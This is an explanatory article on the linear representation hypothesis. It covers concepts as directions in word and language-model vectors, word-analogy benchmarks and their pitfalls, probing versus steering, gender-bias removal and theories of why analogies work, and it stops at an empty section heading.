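# Concepts as directions and transformations in learned representation spaces

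## What it means for a concept to be a direction

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first turn a word, a sentence or a photograph into a list of numbers. This list is a vector, and it is the network's representation of that item. Training adjusts the numbers until the network does its task well (for a language model, predicting the next word), and nobody gives the individual numbers a meaning. Yet many properties that people have names for, such as the gender of a noun or the mood of a film review, correspond to regular patterns in the vectors. The simplest pattern is a shared direction. Going from "man" to "woman" moves the vector in roughly the same direction as going from "king" to "queen". The claim that models represent concepts as directions is called the "linear representation hypothesis", and it has several versions that are easy to confuse.

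### Vectors, differences and angles

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea of writing a meaning as a list of numbers, or vector, to the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in 1957 scored words for pleasantness, emotional intensity and dominance. With these three scores, "heartbreak" becomes (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), a point in three-dimensional space. Current models use hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate need not have a meaning of its own. A representation space is the space that these vectors occupy at a specified place in the network.

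Two coordinates are enough for the arithmetic. The vectors below are invented.

| Word | Vector | Projection onto (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| woman | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| king | (6, 1) | 4.4 |
| queen | (9, 5) | 9.4 |
| actor | (2, 5) | 5.2 |
| actress | (3.5, 7) | 7.7 |

Subtracting "man" from "woman" coordinate by coordinate gives (3, 4), and subtracting "king" from "queen" gives the same vector. By the Pythagorean theorem, its length is 5. Subtracting "actor" from "actress" gives (1.5, 2), which points in the same direction but is half as long.

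Comparing directions requires the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (1.5, 2), this gives 4.5 + 8 = 12.5. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 12.5 / (5 × 2.5) = 1. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite, regardless of the vectors' lengths. A fourth pair with the difference (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 with (3, 4), an angle of about 16 degrees. The differences from real pairs are never perfectly parallel, so in practice one measures how close their cosines are to 1.

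Projection measures how far a vector lies along a given direction. It is the dot product of the vector and the direction, divided by the direction's length. For "king" that is (6 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 4.4.

### From vectors to the next word

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It does so with two sets of vectors. One vector, the context vector $\lambda(x)$, stands for the whole text $x$ so far. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary also has an output vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of a token grows exponentially with the dot product of the two:

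$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to." The model divides each value by the sum over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1, an operation called the softmax.

If the table's vectors are output vectors and the context vector is (0.1, 0.2), "king" scores 0.8 and "queen" scores 1.9, so "queen" is exp(1.1), or about 3, times as likely as "king". The exponent 1.1 is the dot product of the context vector with (3, 4), the difference between the two words' vectors. "Woman" and "man" have the same difference, so "woman" is also about 3 times as likely as "man". The difference between "actress" and "actor" points in the same direction but is half as long, so the exponent is 0.55 and the ratio is about 1.7. In any given context, the relative probability of two words depends on their output vectors only through the difference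 between them, which is a good reason to study differences.

### Three meanings of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. For example, gender is a concept with the values male and female. Two items that differ only in the value of one concept form a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen", or two sentences about the monarch of England that begin with "He" and "She".

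A single pair of words cannot settle which concept their difference represents, so many pairs are needed. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their place in a deck of cards, as *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* points out. Some things that researchers look for inside models also have no obvious second value to form a pair with. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge.

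Granted a supply of pairs, Park and colleagues list three things that people mean when they call a concept linearly represented.

One is that the pair differences line up, as they do in the table.

Another is that a linear probe can read the concept's value. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the products and turns the total into a label or a probability. Projecting onto (3, 4) and labeling everything above 6 female is a linear probe, and it classifies all six words correctly. Lee and colleagues insist that a probe's success shows only that the information is present in the vectors, not that the model uses it.

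Under the remaining meaning, adding a vector, called a steering vector, changes a concept's value and leaves other concepts unchanged. In the toy model, adding (0.1, 0.5) to the context vector changes gender without changing royalty. "Queen" goes from 3 times as likely as "king" to 30 times, while the odds of "king" against "man" stay at 1.35 to 1. Adding (0.3, 0.4), which points along the pair difference, makes "queen" about 37 times as likely as "king", but it also raises the odds of "king" against "man" from 1.35 to about 4. So even in this simple model, the direction in which output vectors differ is not the best direction in which to move the context vector. Park and colleagues prove theorems that connect the three meanings at a model's final layer, given a suitable way of measuring angles.

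### Separable, but not lined up

Nothing guarantees the connection in general. Consider a second invented space:

- king (0, −1) and queen (10, 1), difference (10, 2)
- man (10, −1) and woman (0, 1), difference (−10, 2)

The sign of the last coordinate gives the gender of every word, so a linear probe classifies them all correctly. But the two differences point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. Their average, (0, 2), looks like a gender direction. Adding it to "king" gives exactly "woman", which changes royal status as well as gender. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) warn in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that separability does not guarantee a consistent direction that can be used for editing.

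The reverse failure is also possible. If three male–female word pairs lie on a line at 0 and 5, 4 and 9, and 8 and 13, every difference is 5, but no cutoff separates the male words from the female ones because the last male word, at 8, lies beyond the first female word, at 5. Aligned differences give the direction a word moves when its gender changes, but not its starting position.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two jobs that researchers give to a direction, dividing the space into two regions (reading) and moving a vector from one value to the other (steering). In trained models, different directions can be best at each. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions of equal length for suppressing tool use in Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, on 200 mathematics problems. A linear probe separated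 headings for code from headings for reasoning perfectly, with an AUROC (the chance that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other) of 1.000. The difference between the two class averages scored 0.945. But when used for steering, the difference of averages suppressed tool use much more, to an average of 0.235 compared with 1.235 for the probe. The probe still had some effect, since average tool use was 1.755 with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

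*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone and Ettorre, 2026) measured the angle between a direction that distinguished real from made-up entities with perfect accuracy and another that made the model refuse to answer. The cosine between them was 0.12, or about 83 degrees. For a different property, whether the model writes its output as clean JSON (a data format) or wraps it in markup, a single direction both detected the property and controlled it. The exact angle should be interpreted cautiously, because when a concept is easy to detect, a great many directions detect it, and a probe is only one of them. Galeone and Ettorre conclude that the angle cannot be used to tell whether a concept can be steered. Testing whether a direction steers requires adding it to the model's activations and looking at the output.

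### Shared direction and fixed shift

"The differences line up" still leaves open whether they must agree in length. Write $\phi(z)$ for the vector of an item $z$, and let $z$ and $z'$ be a counterfactual pair going from value $a$ to value $b$. A shared direction means that one vector $v$ serves for all such pairs, up to a scale factor that may change from pair to pair:

$$\phi(z') - \phi(z) = \alpha\, v$$

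A fixed shift is the stronger claim that the factor is always 1:

$$\phi(z') - \phi(z) = v$$

"Actor" and "actress" fit the shared direction (3, 4) with $\alpha = 0.5$, but not the fixed shift. Sonthalia and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to be any real number, which taken literally would let one pair point exactly opposite to another. Park and colleagues require a positive factor, which is surely right if male-to-female is to be a direction and not merely a line.

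Research papers switch between the two claims. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) assumed a fixed shift, in which all pairs in a relation differ by the same offset, but their test was less strict. They scaled every word vector to length 1, computed where the answer should be, and accepted the word with the highest cosine to that point. An offset of somewhat the wrong length or angle could still produce the right word if no other word was closer, so a correct answer is weaker evidence for a fixed shift than it seems.

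### Perpendicular by default

On a sheet of paper, two arrows drawn at random are seldom close to perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions they nearly always are. The derivation is short. Turn the space so that one of the two random directions lies along the first axis, which changes no angles. The cosine is now the first coordinate of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0, and its standard deviation is

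$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In two dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a typical size of 0.71. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of the Gemma model that *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* discusses, it is about 0.022, and a typical pair of random directions is within a degree or two of a right angle. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the general result as "almost always almost orthogonal", where orthogonal means perpendicular.

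Several claims about concepts are claims that two directions are perpendicular. For instance, the direction for gender is said to be perpendicular to the direction for language because the two concepts can vary independently. A cosine of 0.02 between them is not evidence of this, because two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine about that close to zero. A cosine of 0.5 there would be more than 22 standard deviations from zero. The cosine of 0.12 that Galeone and Ettorre found would be more than five, which is too large to be chance but far too small for the two directions to be the same.

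The formula assumes directions are spread evenly over the space. A trained model's vectors may be concentrated in part of it, and then unrelated differences can have larger cosines than the predicted $1/\sqrt{d}$. It is safer to measure a baseline from the model's own vectors. Sonthalia and colleagues, for example, compare their matched pairs with pairs drawn at random from the same images.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) builds on this fact and shows, in small networks, that a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, if few of the concepts are present at once.

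### How the term spread

Modern work on concepts as directions starts with word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft Research took the vectors that a language model had learned from 320 million words of broadcast news and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came very close to "queen". They also tested vectors on 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", and the best vectors got 39.6 percent right. Guessing would have scored a small fraction of one percent, and nobody had trained the model to do analogies.

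The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" took longer to catch on. Lee and colleagues found it in two papers unrelated to neural networks, one from 1976 on how people picture numbers and one from 2001 on animal cognition. They credit Elhage and colleagues with popularizing it in 2022 by describing "features of the input" as "directions in activation space", where activations are the numbers inside a network. Elhage and colleagues expected such directions because most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction.

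Chris Olah, who co-wrote this statement of the hypothesis, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated two claims. One is that each feature has a single dimension. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considered the second claim much deeper. Others distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, about all the features a network uses, from a weak version about some of them.

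The term "linear representation hypothesis" spread nevertheless. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 and counted 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to Elhage and colleagues, though the largest proportional increase came in 2024, when Park and colleagues published a paper with the phrase in its title. A large share of the papers that Lee and colleagues classified assume the hypothesis to justify using linear probes, steering vectors and similar tools, and do not test it.

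## Gender as a difference between word vectors

Gender became the standard example of a concept direction through word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen et al., 2013) describes two versions of the method. CBOW ("continuous bag of words") averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it to predict the missing word. Skip-gram predicts the words around a given word, up to ten places away, with fewer training examples from the more distant ones.

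Skip-gram gives each word two vectors: a word vector $w$, and a neighbor vector $c$ used when the word appears as a neighbor of another. In its simplest form, the probability of finding neighbor $c$ near word $w$ follows the softmax formula of a language model, with $w$ as the context vector and $c$ as the output vector.

Whenever "crown" appears near "queen" in the training text, the program adjusts the two words' vectors to increase their dot product. "Crown" also appears near "king", so "king" and "queen" acquire similar vectors. Although nobody labels words as male or female, their vectors still differ because "she" and "her" appear near "queen" more often than near "king", just as they appear near "woman" more often than near "man".

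Neither version has the hidden layer of a full neural network, so training takes little computation. Skip-gram trained on 783 million words in about three days, while an earlier recurrent network took about eight weeks on one processor to train on 320 million.

### Scoring an analogy

As in the earlier test on grammatical analogies, the answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" is the word with the highest cosine to a target vector:

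$$t = \text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman}$$

Mikolov and colleagues accepted only the exact word they expected, so synonyms counted as errors. They also excluded the question's three words from the possible answers, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Their test set has 19,544 questions on 14 relations. Five relations are "semantic" (capitals, currencies, man–woman pairs such as "brother" and "sister") and nine are "syntactic" (plurals, past tenses, comparatives). With the same 320 million words of training text and 640 coordinates per vector, the percentages of correct answers were:

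| Source of the vectors | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

The best vectors had 1,000 coordinates and came from skip-gram trained on 6 billion words of Google News. Their accuracy was 66.1 percent on the semantic questions and 65.1 percent on the syntactic ones.

These scores contain very little information about gender. According to *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016), 506 of the 8,869 semantic questions are about gender, while 7,497 are about capitals and American cities. A set of vectors could fail every gender question and still score 94 percent on the semantic part.

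### The excluded words

Linzen repeated the test without excluding the words in the question. In 93 percent of cases, the word nearest to the target was the one in the position of "king" in king − man + woman, and in another 5 percent it was the one in the position of "woman".

Accuracy falls sharply when the question words are allowed as answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that it fell from 74 percent to 21 percent for the Google News vectors. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, reports a drop from 72 percent to 19 percent for 300-coordinate GloVe vectors, which are fitted to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. GloVe vectors with 50 coordinates scored lower than these when the question words were excluded, at 46 percent, but higher when they were allowed, at 30 percent.

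A short calculation shows what "queen" needs in order to beat "king". Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write $d$ for woman − man. The target is king + $d$, and it is closer to "queen" than to "king" if its dot product with queen − king is positive. Multiplying out gives the condition

$$d \cdot (\text{queen} - \text{king}) > 1 - \text{king}\cdot\text{queen}$$

For vectors of length 1, the right-hand side is half the squared length of queen − king. If the two differences are equally long, dividing both sides by this squared length shows that the cosine of the angle between them must exceed 1/2, so the angle must be less than 60 degrees.

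Real differences usually point in directions further apart than that. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, sorted relations into four broad kinds and found average cosines between differences of 0.03 to 0.30 in the Google News vectors. Schluter had attributed the failures to the two words of a pair being so close together that their difference nearly vanishes. Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation because the differences are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Length also drops out of the condition above, so the failures come from the directions of the differences.

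Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers makes a correct answer much weaker evidence about geometry. "Queen" then only has to score higher than the remaining words, and it may be the nearest of them to "king" whatever the difference between "woman" and "man" is. The exclusion is still defensible because, as Linzen concedes, any person who understood the question would do the same.

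### Answering with part of the question

That possibility is easy to test by leaving out part of the question. Linzen did this using word2vec vectors trained with a context of up to five words on each side. The full method scored 60 percent. Leaving out "man" and searching for the word closest to both "king" and "woman" scored 31 percent. Returning the nearest neighbor of "king" scored 24 percent. For plurals, the nearest neighbor alone was right 70 percent of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction, by singular minus plural, was right 45 percent of the time.

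Vectors from a two-word window had the lowest total score, 53 percent, but they gave the strongest evidence of consistent differences, because the two shortcuts scored only 12 and 11 percent on them.

Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90 to 53 percent for well-known capitals. If the differences were parallel, accuracy should not have changed, because reversing a question only switches the sign of the difference. Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbor shortcut's accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.72.

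The algebra of the score explains why the shortcuts do so well. The dot product of the target with "queen" splits into three terms:

$$t\cdot\text{queen} = \text{king}\cdot\text{queen} + d\cdot(\text{queen}-\text{king}) + d\cdot\text{king}$$

Only the middle term measures whether the differences point in the same direction. Fournier and colleagues found that the first term, the similarity of the two words in the pair, is large compared with the others. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, reached a similar conclusion and argued against using vector offsets as a benchmark or as a model of relations between words.

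Scores also depend on which relations are in the test. In 2016, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published a more varied test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has ten relations of each of four kinds, with 50 word pairs per relation, and accepts more than one answer where several are right (Association for Computational Linguistics, *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*). According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe's accuracy was 75 percent on the early analogy tests and below 30 percent on BATS.

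GloVe's regularities can be real despite the drop, because BATS gives equal weight to kinds of relation that the early tests barely covered, and the offset method does badly on most of them. In the breakdown by Fournier and colleagues, GloVe scores 65 percent on inflection (plurals, verb endings), 28 percent on encyclopedic facts such as capitals, 17 percent on derivation (forming new words with prefixes and suffixes) and 8 percent on lexicographic relations such as synonyms and antonyms, for an average of 29 percent.

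### Comparing the differences directly

Measuring the angle between pair differences is the obvious way to test whether they point in the same direction. Fournier and colleagues scale the difference for each pair in a relation to length 1, then average the cosines between every two differences.

A positive average does not yet show that the pairing matters. If male words lay in one region of the space and female words in another, every arrow from the first region to the second would point roughly the same way, including the one from "king" to "actress". So Fournier and colleagues also shuffle the second words within each relation and compute the same cosines for the wrong pairs. Their "pairing consistency score" is the chance that a cosine between two true differences exceeds a cosine between two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if the true pairs always line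 up better. For the Google News vectors on BATS:

| Kind of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations do share a direction, but only loosely, since a cosine of 0.295 is an angle of about 73 degrees. For encyclopedic relations, nearly all of the alignment remains after shuffling, so it comes from the two groups of words lying in different regions of the space. When Fournier and colleagues matched words from those relations with words from unrelated lists of the same kind, the mean cosine was 0.260, higher than for the true pairs.

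How much the pairing of male and female words matters depends on the use. Two separate regions are enough to tell male words from female ones, but getting from "king" to "queen" rather than "actress" requires vectors that reflect the pairing. The familiar plots of parallel lines between male and female words can't show whether vectors do this. Schluter points out that the usual way of flattening vectors to two dimensions keeps the directions in which the plotted words vary most, which produces roughly parallel lines almost automatically when the words form two clusters.

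The direct measure also changes how the sets of word vectors rank. Numberbatch, a set that draws on a hand-built store of knowledge, scores 36 percent on BATS inflection questions, compared with 69 percent for word2vec. But its pairing consistency on the same relations is 0.924, the highest of the six sets compared.

### Why many pairs are better than one

Mikolov and colleagues noticed that averaging the differences of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, also improved on earlier results by averaging, and attributed the weakness of a single pair's difference to the idiosyncrasies of individual words.

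The gain is easy to calculate. Let the differences have length 1 and a mean cosine of $m$ with one another. The squared length of the average of $n$ of them is $1/n + m(n-1)/n$, because each difference has a dot product of 1 with itself and $m$ on average with the others. A new pair from the same relation therefore has an expected cosine with that average of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{n-1}{n}\,m}}$$

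Using more example pairs helps because what the pairs have in common adds up, while their peculiarities partly cancel. With $m = 0.295$, the value for inflection, one pair gives 0.295, ten give 0.49 and fifty give 0.53. The limit is $\sqrt{m}$, or 0.54, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten pairs.

Subtracting each male word's vector from its female partner's and averaging the differences, without rescaling them, gives the same result as subtracting the average male vector from the average female vector, however the words are paired. An averaged gender direction that works well is therefore good evidence that the two groups differ consistently, but it provides no evidence that "king" belongs with "queen".

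### Finding and removing a gender direction

If word vectors contain gender, they may also contain prejudice about gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for it with a variation on the analogy method. They fixed one pair, such as "she" and "he", and searched the vocabulary for other pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction. They kept only pairs whose unit-length vectors lay within a distance of 1, so that the two words would be related. Human raters then judged some pairs appropriate, such as "sister" and "brother", and others stereotypical, such as "nurse" and "doctor".

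Nissim and colleagues show that such examples depend heavily on how the search is set up. The usual search excludes the question words from the possible answers. It completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "gynecologist" and "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" in the Google News vectors. Both answers are "doctor" when the question words are allowed. The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" likewise changes from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The search method of Bolukbasi and colleagues pairs "doctor" with "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "doctors" or "woman", depending on the distance limit and vocabulary size.

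But the answer "doctor" does not show that the vectors are unbiased. The same procedure returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to", even though "king" is a gendered word. The test cannot give the unbiased answer when the question words are excluded, and it nearly always gives that answer when they are allowed. Nissim and colleagues accept that the vectors contain human biases and object only to using analogies to measure them.

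A more direct measure is the projection of a word onto a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained that direction from several pairs like "she" and "he", by finding the line along which the words in the pairs vary most around their midpoints. If $g$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, then $w \cdot g$ is the gender component of a word $w$. For words such as "nurse" that should be neutral, they subtracted it:

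$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

The resulting vector is perpendicular to $g$. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component. An additional step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally distant from both words in the pair.

In an invented example where the first coordinate is the gender direction, the vectors for four words are nurse (2, 3, 1), receptionist (2, 3, 0), engineer (−2, −3, 1) and mechanic (−2, −3, 0). Subtracting the gender component sets every first coordinate to 0. The second coordinate is still 3 for "nurse" and "receptionist" and −3 for "engineer" and "mechanic", so a linear probe can separate the two pairs as well as before.

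Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found the same thing in real word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). After the gender direction was subtracted, words with the same gender stereotype were still close together, and a classifier could still recover which gender each word had been associated with. Words with the same stereotype share many neighbors in text besides "he" and "she", and their vectors reflect those neighbors too. The gender direction therefore contains some, but not all, of the vectors' information about gender.

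Attributes with more than two groups need more than one direction. If each of three groups, such as three religions, has one vector, subtracting the mean of the three leaves vectors that add up to zero. Any one of them then follows from the other two, so together they span at most a plane. The same calculation gives a single line for two groups and at most $k-1$ dimensions for $k$ groups. In 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues extended the removal method to race and religion as well as gender by subtracting a word's projection onto the whole subspace.

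The analogies used to illustrate the bias were flawed. According to Nissim and colleagues, the questions in the first version of the paper were accidentally reversed, yet the paper still reported the expected prejudices. In the second version, a word from the question would have ranked above the reported answer in five of the six examples if it had been allowed as an answer. One answer in the third version ranked 7,172nd on average. These flaws concern the examples but don't affect the geometry of the method for removing bias.

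### Why the differences line up

Word2vec is not explicitly trained to make differences parallel, and it could group similar words together without doing so. Schluter points out that swapping the vectors of "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" would leave the average similarity among words for nationalities unchanged but break every analogy that involved them. So the parallel differences must come from something in the text beyond the grouping of similar words.

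The natural candidate is a regularity in word frequencies. For a word $w$ and a neighbor $c$, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often $c$ occurs near $w$ than it occurs in general:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one common form of skip-gram training amounts to fitting $w \cdot c$ to this quantity. Suppose the fit is exact. Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" removes $P(c)$ and leaves

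$$(\text{queen} - \text{king})\cdot c = \log\frac{P(c \mid \text{queen})}{P(c \mid \text{king})}$$

"Woman" and "man" obey the same equation. Now assume that the two ratios agree for every neighbor. If "she" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", it is also eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", and if "bread" is equally common near "queen" and "king", it is equally common near "woman" and "man". Then the right-hand sides are equal, and

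$$\big[(\text{queen}-\text{king}) - (\text{woman}-\text{man})\big]\cdot c = 0 \quad\text{for every } c$$

The vector in brackets is perpendicular to every neighbor vector. If the neighbor vectors span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so queen − king equals woman − man.

Equal ratios give a fixed shift, but they are a strong condition. Two pairs still share a direction if the log ratios of one are a constant positive multiple of those of the other.

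The derivation needs a good fit as well as equal ratios, but real vectors fit only approximately. A few hundred coordinates cannot reproduce a table with millions of entries, and the logarithm is minus infinity for words that never occur together. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and found a mean correlation of 0.64 between its vectors and those that an exact linear relation to PMI would give.

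### Three proofs and their assumptions

Researchers have used several proofs to try to explain why the ratios should agree, or why small disagreements should not matter. Arora and colleagues (2016) model text as a random walk through a space of meanings, in which words close to the current position are likely to come next. They assume that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which keeps errors in the ratios from growing. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that if word vectors spread evenly, all the main directions of variation in the PMI table would be equally strong. In Wikipedia text, the strengths of these directions differ widely.

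Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) link PMI to the lengths of word vectors without assuming this evenness. But their proof requires the vectors of the four words in an analogy to lie in one plane, which Fournier and Dunbar consider unlikely because the differences are so far from parallel. The four corners of a parallelogram always lie in a plane, so this condition assumes much of the parallelogram structure that needs explaining.

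Allen and Hospedales (2019) rearrange the equation as king + woman = man + queen and treat the two sides as paraphrases of each other. If the words around "king" and "woman" when they occur together resemble the words around "man" and "queen" when they occur together, the PMI values on the two sides match, apart from error terms for statistical dependence within each pair.

Fournier and Dunbar checked this on the same Wikipedia text. Only 16 percent of the required combinations from BATS occurred together within a window of five words, yet vectors trained on that text with that window did as well on analogies as expected. For the combinations that did occur, they ranked 100 million word pairs by how well each paraphrased the first side of the analogy. The correct pair typically ranked millions of places down the list. That is better than random for most relations, but far too low to explain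 how the method finds the one right word. Word vectors can evidently support an analogy even when words such as "king" and "woman" never occur near each other in the text.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues instead assume that a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or male and royal or common, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it in text. The rate at which two words occur together, divided by the rate expected by chance, is then a product of factors, one for each attribute.

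Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gender factor is 1.5 for two words of the same gender and 0.5 otherwise, and that the royalty factor is 1.8 for two words of the same rank and 0.2 otherwise. Near the word "duchess", this gives:

| Word | Gender factor | Royalty factor | Product | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| king | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| woman | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
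| man | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The ratio of "queen" to "king" is 3, and so is the ratio of "woman" to "man", because the royalty factor cancels, so the condition of the derivation holds exactly. Logarithms are needed because the two gender differences in the table are 1.8 and 0.2 in the raw products, but both are 1.10 after taking logarithms.

With $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ possible words, but the table of logarithms needs at most $d+1$ dimensions. Analogies become exact once the vectors have about that many coordinates, and stay exact if more are added. When vectors are fitted to the raw products instead, the additional coordinates represent combinations of attributes, such as being both female and royal, and distort the parallelogram. Results from the Wikipedia data are consistent with this. On the 2013 test, vectors fitted to logarithms gave more accurate answers than vectors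 fitted to the raw values, and their accuracy levels off as coordinates are added.

Analogies still worked very well in the model with 12 attributes after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85 percent of the words at random, which removes more than 97 percent of the table, and added noise to the rest. Noise harms them when the vectors have many coordinates, because the later coordinates fit the noise. This may help explain why Fournier and colleagues measured loose angles in vectors of 300 coordinates when the theory predicts exact parallelograms, though nobody has shown that it explains the whole difference.

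The model also explains the surprising 2020 finding by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos that analogies still work even when the training text contains no direct co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". With 8 attributes, the table has 256 words and 65,536 entries, and deleting every pair that differs only in gender removes 256 of them. The evidence that "queen" is female comes from its co-occurrence with all the other words. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly changed.

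Korchinski and colleagues still assume that attributes act independently in real text. If the words that appear near mentions of female monarchs differ from those near male ones for reasons unrelated to women and men in general, the factors no longer separate, and the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" no longer matches the one for "man" and "woman". They also leave out words with several senses, such as "bank", whose single vector has to fit the neighbors of every sense.

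## Exact definitions, tested on word pairs in LLaMA-2

Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every text. A large language model also has one fixed output vector per token, but its context vector changes with the text, so gender could have a direction among the output vectors, the context vectors, or both. Park and colleagues define the two directions separately, prove that one can be used to measure a concept and the other to change it, and test both on LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. Their version has seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

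### A concept as a cause of the next word

Park and colleagues treat a concept $W$ as a hidden variable that is influenced by the context and in turn influences the next word. After "Long live the", for instance, the concept may be the ruler's gender, and its value, male or female, determines whether the next word is "king" or "queen".

For simplicity, Park and colleagues give each concept two values, 0 and 1, in a fixed order, so male⇒female has the opposite sign from female⇒male. They also assume that the output word determines the concept's value $W$, so "king" always means $W=0$. A list of counterfactual pairs $(Y(0), Y(1))$ then specifies the concept completely. For gender, the list includes (man, woman) and (king, queen).

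Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be in French and Russian at once. Separability depends on which combinations are possible, not how often they occur, so gender and language would still be separable if most French texts were about men.

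### The direction that reads a concept

The output direction of a concept, $\bar\gamma_W$, is a direction that the output vectors of all its counterfactual pairs share, with a factor $\alpha$ that may vary from pair to pair:

$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The first theorem ties this direction to probing. Under the softmax formula, the odds between two words such as "king" and "queen" depend on their output vectors only through the difference:

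$$\log\frac{P(Y(1)\mid\lambda)}{P(Y(0)\mid\lambda)} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))\big) = \alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W$$

This completes the proof. The coordinates of $\bar\gamma_W$ are the weights of a linear probe on the context vector, and the same weights, up to scale, work for every pair.

Building this probe requires a list of word pairs but no labeled texts. Park and colleagues regard it as closer to an ideal probe than a trained one is. If French text were mostly about men, a classifier trained to recognize French might also pick up on gender, while the direction from "king" to "roi" would not. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the usual linear probe learns both its weights and its threshold from labeled examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that those weights will match $\bar\gamma_W$.

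### The direction that changes a concept

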